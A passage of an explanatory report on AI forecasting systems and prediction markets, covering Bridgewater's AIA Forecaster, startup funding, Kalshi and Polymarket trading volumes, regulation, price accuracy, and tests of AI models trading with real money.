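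Sooth Labs, founded by former Meta employees, was raising the largest sum, about $50 million at a valuation of roughly $335 million, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneers Back Startup Building Models to Predict Events* (2026). Its backers include Yann LeCun and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. The sum is also the least certain, because Bloomberg described a round still in progress. Doolpa's *Sooth Labs Raises $50M Seed Led by Felicis to Build AI Models* (2026) treated the money as already raised but relied on Bloomberg. Sooth had no public product or prices that spring. If the round closed, Sooth alone raised at least five times what Coefficient Giving had planned to spend on its whole call for AI forecasting and reasoning projects.

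### Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster

The investment firm Bridgewater has explained the design of its AIA Forecaster in more detail than FutureSearch has explained its best system. Ten agents research each question separately (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025, *AIA Forecaster*). A supervisor agent then looks for points on which they disagree and runs more searches to settle them. The supervisor replaces the agents' average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change.

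Finally, a formula moves the forecast further from 50%, because language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. It multiplies the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by about 1.73, so 60% becomes 67% and 80% becomes 92%.

In a pastcasting test on 498 ForecastBench questions, a single agent scored 0.118 and the average of ten agents' forecasts scored 0.114. The supervisor improved this to about 0.113, and the full system, including the formula, scored 0.108. The superforecasters' median forecast scored 0.111, too close to the full system's score for the researchers to tell which was more accurate.

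The AIA Forecaster did worse against traders. The researchers tested it on 322 prediction-market contracts on politics, economics and technology, with forecasts at five dates for each. The system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, where lower scores are more accurate. But a weighted average, with one third on the system and two thirds on the price, scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that the price lacked. A trader can profit from a system that is less accurate than the market overall, so trading profits do not show that an AI forecaster is more accurate than the market.

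Some of that extra information could be leakage. Lightning Rod's *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* explains that even a subtle leak distorts comparisons with market prices, because the traders had no access to later news. But leakage would have helped the system, so it can't explain why the system lost to the market.

### What secret trading adds to public knowledge

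The most striking profit claim comes from Preseen, whose founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, doubling the money about every two weeks. Alexander believes the claim but gives no trading records, and people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about their results. When Alexander asked whether he could do it again, the founder said no, because his AI had already taken the easy money and people with similar systems were starting to compete for what was left.

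If the story is true, many of Kalshi's prices were badly wrong, and Preseen's trades probably improved them. Everyone can see the new prices, even if Preseen never explains its trades. But the public learns only a number, and only on questions where people trade enough to make the effort worthwhile.

Bridgewater's results give a rough idea of how much this could improve prices on busy markets. If prices had fully reflected the AIA Forecaster's information, their score would have improved from 0.111 to 0.106, or about 4%. The gain may be much larger on neglected markets, but traders can make less money there.

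Companies can be more open than this. FutureSearch has published its Kalshi program, benchmark questions and real-money trades, and the research group Epoch AI republishes FutureSearch's benchmark results for individual models. But FutureSearch keeps private how its best system works, which is what a competitor or a public-interest group would most like to copy.

### What paying clients want

Traders can act on an accurate forecast themselves, but most other customers have to persuade someone else in their organisation first. Cultivate Labs and its predecessor have run forecasting projects for more than 150 companies, government agencies and think tanks. According to their founder, clients cancelled because too few employees took part or because nobody used the forecasts, never because the forecasts were inaccurate or the software was poor. Managers ignored accurate warnings about late products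 and budget overruns because acting on them would have meant admitting a mistake or giving up some control.

A founder has an interest in blaming the clients, and the forecasts may have gone unused because they weren't very useful. Still, the account suggests that better accuracy alone will not bring in many customers outside finance. AI forecasters solve the first problem, because they don't need employees to take part, but companies like Mantic and Sooth will still face the second if they sell to executives and officials. Cultivate Labs now presents its forecasts as part of a broader analysis of a few possible futures, because senior people rarely think in single probabilities.

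Startups can respond quickly when customers want a different kind of forecast. FutureSearch read a draft in which Alexander, too, complained about how prediction markets handle conditional questions. It then expanded its product to forecast the effects of decisions, such as how a party's choice of candidate would change its chance of winning. It plans to include conditional questions, longer time horizons and very unlikely events in future versions of its benchmark. For now, customers can buy these forecasts, but they have much less evidence that the forecasts are accurate than they have for ordinary ones.

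Even an enthusiast for AI forecasting may not act on its forecasts. Alexander asked FutureSearch and Preseen how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centres. FutureSearch put the chance at 1% and Preseen at 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. Alexander decided that the question was probably outside what AI forecasters are good at, and did not give up on the treaty.

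## Kalshi and Polymarket

A trader can profit from a good forecast only when other people will bet against it, and since mid-2025 far more people have been willing to do so. People traded less than $5 billion on Kalshi and Polymarket combined in September 2025 and about $24 billion in April 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*. In October 2026, trading across all prediction markets reached a record $123.6 billion, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That figure comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has invested in Kalshi.

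### How much money is involved

These totals are notional, so every contract counts as $1 whatever the buyer paid for it. Someone who spends $50 on 1,000 contracts at 5 cents each adds $1,000 to the volume. In October, traders paid $22.7 billion, or about 18 cents per contract. The same dollar can also pay for several bets in a month. Open interest, the money at stake in contracts that have not yet paid out, was only $3.1 billion.

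Notional volume grew by 58% between September and October, but the cash traders paid grew by only 25%. Part of the record therefore came from traders buying cheaper contracts, at an average of 18 cents instead of about 23. Traders still paid more in October than in all of 2025.

Both companies make a lot of money. Kalshi's annualized revenue, meaning its current pace projected over 12 months, passed $4 billion in July during the football World Cup, according to 董's *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元*, a Chinese-language article based on The Information's reporting. Polymarket told CNBC in November that its annualized revenue had passed $1.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026). In late October, investors valued Kalshi at $40 billion, up from $22 billion in May, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion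 Valuation* (2026). Polymarket was raising money at about half that valuation. Prediction markets collected $647 million in fees in October. At that rate, they take about half a day to collect the $8–10 million that Coefficient Giving had planned for its AI forecasting call.

### What people trade on

Most of this money has little to do with the questions that interest donors. Pew Research Center broke down the trading from July 2024 to spring 2026:

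| Topic | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Sport | 80% | 39% |
| Cryptocurrency | 7% | 20% |
| Politics | 4% | 32% |
| Everything else | 9% | 10% |

The last row groups science and AI with weather and "mention markets", where people bet on which words a public figure will say.

Much of the political trading is on who will win elections, which is of limited help in choosing a policy. Of the $8.5 billion traded on the 2024 US elections, 94% was on the presidential race, according to figures in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026). The 2026 midterms drew $2.7 billion, about 2% of what prediction markets handled in October. People had already traded more on the 2028 presidential race than on the midterms.

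Much of the recent boom comes from sports betting. On 13 September, American football alone made up 59% of notional volume, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume* (2026). Parlays, which pay only if several outcomes all happen, accounted for about $68 billion of Kalshi's $142 billion volume in the third quarter, according to Gouker's *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings* (2026).

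Weekly trading outside sport also grew, from about $200 million in July 2025 to $3.6 billion in the summer of 2026, according to a16z crypto's *Charts*. Kalshi says its annualized revenue from these markets has passed $1 billion. It also plans to offer contracts on the price of computing power.

Whether the demand lasts depends partly on the law. Several US states consider sports contracts illegal gambling and have taken action against Kalshi, according to The Block's *Prediction markets explode in 2025* (2025). Utah charged the company and its founders the week of its October funding round (Tupikova, *Kalshi Series G Led by Wellington and Sequoia Values It at $40bn*, 2026). The federal regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, claims sole authority over these markets. K&L Gates expects the dispute to continue until Congress or the Supreme Court settles it (*2026 Mid-Year Prediction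 Market Report*, 2026).

The regulator's proposed rule would treat sport as "gaming", which would let the regulator review sports contracts and block any it found contrary to the public interest. Elections would not count as gaming, and the regulator would look more favourably on contracts whose prices give people useful information. The more informative contracts therefore look safer than sports contracts, which are the most popular, although contracts on war and terrorism would also be open to review. Without sport, Kalshi would lose most of its volume, but it could probably carry on as a much smaller business. In October and November 2024, before it offered any sports contracts, politics made up 90% of its trading.

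### How accurate the prices are

*Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that Kalshi's researchers checked 2.3 million bets made between the company's launch in 2021 and mid-2026. Prices had a Brier score of 0.02 just before a market closed and about 0.09 three months earlier. They were most accurate on elections and economic indicators and less accurate on sport and mention markets. Hoffman compares the three-month score with the Forecasting Research Institute's results and finds it level with superforecasters and better than leading AI models.

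That comparison doesn't work, because the superforecasters and AI models answered different questions from Kalshi's traders. Exchanges often list a separate contract for each possible outcome, most of which are easy to predict. For example, someone who sees ten equally likely candidates for a nomination and gives each a 10% chance will score 0.09 on the ten contracts, the same as Kalshi's traders did at three months. The score of 0.02 at closing is even less informative, because the result is often nearly certain by then.

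A better test compares Kalshi with other forecasts of the same events. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) describes a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper in which Diercks, Katz and Wright did this for the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from 2022 to June 2025. The outcome that Kalshi's traders considered most likely on the day before each meeting always happened. This was a statistically significant improvement on the forecast from interest-rate futures, which banks and funds usually watch.

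The improvement depends largely on one meeting, in September 2024, when the Fed cut rates by half a percentage point. Kalshi's traders had leaned towards a cut of that size, while other forecasters were split. Those forecasters got every other decision in the period right. On inflation and unemployment, Kalshi's errors were almost the same as those of Bloomberg's survey of economists. Katz thinks the markets are also useful because they show how uncertain traders are and because their prices change within minutes of the news, whereas the New York Fed surveys the big bond dealers only every six weeks.

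Prices on busy economic markets are about as good as the professional forecasts that already existed. Good prices also don't always have much effect. Alexander had predicted that high-volume markets on world events would revolutionize society. Now that these markets exist, he thinks their prices are good, but he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, "I don't feel revolutionized."

### AI tools and trading bots

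Several kinds of AI operate on these exchanges, and most don't forecast anything. Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara told Bloomberg in June 2026 that the company had built an agent that looks for gaps in the wording of new contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. Small differences in wording can decide a bet. In one case, traders bet on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros." on an earnings call. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi ruled that this did not count.

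The agent also gathers news, studies competitors' offerings and suggests new contracts to list. Clear wording makes a price easier to interpret, but the agent doesn't estimate probabilities. Neither does an AI-written news summary beside a contract, or a chatbot that quotes market prices, unless the AI also gives its own probability.

Many trading bots don't need to forecast either. Some use arbitrage. Suppose Kalshi sells a contract on a candidate's victory for 40 cents, while Polymarket sells a contract on the same candidate's defeat for 57 cents. A bot that buys both pays 97 cents and collects $1 whoever wins, as long as the fees are small and the two exchanges' rules match. Other bots rely on speed, for example by buying the moment the Fed publishes its decision, before slower traders have withdrawn their old offers. Because bots like these trade so often, bots' share of trading volume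 is weak evidence about AI forecasting.

Preseen's and FutureSearch's systems do estimate probabilities, but the companies report their own results. *Prediction Arena* is a more open test. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade on Kalshi for 57 days from 12 January 2026. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and two versions of Grok. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, and could search the web, write notes and trade. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market. The researchers kept the scaffold simple because they wanted to test the models themselves.

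All six models lost money on Kalshi, between 16.0% and 30.8% of their accounts. The losses may exaggerate how badly they forecast, because a bot that trades this often repeatedly pays fees and the gap between the buying and selling price. The models also had to choose from a fixed list of 29 types of market, including some, such as cryptocurrencies, that FutureSearch's program avoids.

The same models lost only 1.1% on average on Polymarket, where they could search for any market they liked. But they started there four weeks later, so the difference may have nothing to do with the choice of markets. One version of Grok won 71.4% of its settled bets on Polymarket, which doesn't by itself mean it made a profit, because a trader who pays 80 cents per contract needs to win more than 80% of the time to do so. In the study, models that did more research did no better, but six models are too few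 to establish that research doesn't help.

Models do even less well when they can't look anything up. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without news or web search. On the more recent half, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always forecasting the overall share of questions that resolved "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.1, even though its later training data may have covered some of the outcomes. Newer models do much better in the Metaculus tournaments, where they can read the news, so perhaps most of their advantage comes from how they use the news.

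Li and colleagues did not compare the models with market prices, so their results can't show whether any of the models could have traded profitably. Bridgewater made that comparison, and even its more elaborate system was less accurate than the market. Newer models have since surpassed the ones used in all these tests.

### What a correct forecast earns

A forecaster who can beat the market earns more on questions where they can invest more before the price moves. Suppose a contract costs 40 cents and the event has a true chance of 50%. A trader who can invest $5,000 gets 12,500 contracts, worth $6,250 on average, for an expected profit of $1,250. If they can invest only $500, the expected profit is $125. Alexander estimates that a person needs several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to work out the right probability, so the smaller market is hardly worth the effort.

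The time until a question resolves matters as much as the size of the market. Either trade earns 25% on average, which is excellent if the question resolves next month. If it resolves in 14 years, like Alexander's question about respiratory infections in 2040, the return is about 1.6% a year before any interest the exchange pays on positions. The trader could sell early if the price rose to 50 cents, but only if other people came to agree and wanted to buy. If nobody has set up a market on the question, a forecaster can't earn anything by trading on it, even if a correct forecast would be useful to a government or a charity.

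Popular questions can partly overcome the problem of time, as trading on the 2028 election shows. But bets that run for many years are rare enough that the trade press uses "long-dated" for much shorter ones. Finance Magnates' *Prediction Market Open Interest Hits $1B* applies the term to the 2026 midterms, which were then six months away.

The exchanges have limited incentive to change this. According to Gouker and Ramsey (2026) in *The Moat For Prediction Markets Is Trading, Not Pricing*, most customers just want to gamble, and sports betting companies have won them over more with marketing and bonuses than with good prices. Polymarket charged no fees on geopolitics and world events as of the summer, according to Asplund in *Kalshi at $3.5B/year*, so it earned nothing directly from trades on some of its most informative contracts.

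Professional investors care more about accuracy. About 500 institutions were using Kalshi by September, and they made up a quarter of its trading volume, not counting market makers (firms that continuously offer to buy and sell). But Hoffman's examples of what these investors want to know are interest rates, job figures and Tesla's deliveries, which professional analysts already forecast.

Cheap AI forecasters could make smaller markets worthwhile. FutureSearch's Kalshi program spends about $0.60 researching a question, so an expected profit of $125 would easily cover the cost, and a bot can bet on hundreds of markets a week. Bots could also act as market makers on obscure questions, giving anyone who disagreed with the price someone to trade with. If AI agents also wrote and checked the contracts, an exchange could list thousands of questions that would not attract enough human traders.

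Bots' profits still have to come from other traders. In sport they come from fans, and Alexander expects bots to end up competing with one another for the fans' money. Few people would bet for fun on whether a new safeguard will reduce cyberattacks, so bots would trade mostly with each other, or with insiders who already knew the answer and would take the bots' money. Bots that run on the same few models would also tend to agree, so they would have little reason to trade with each other. Lower research costs also wouldn't shorten a 14-year wait.

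Someone could subsidize such a market by covering the bots' losses. It would often be simpler to buy the AI's forecast directly for a few dollars. The subsidy makes more sense when people have private knowledge that an AI can't find online, because the chance of profit gives them a reason to reveal it through their trades.
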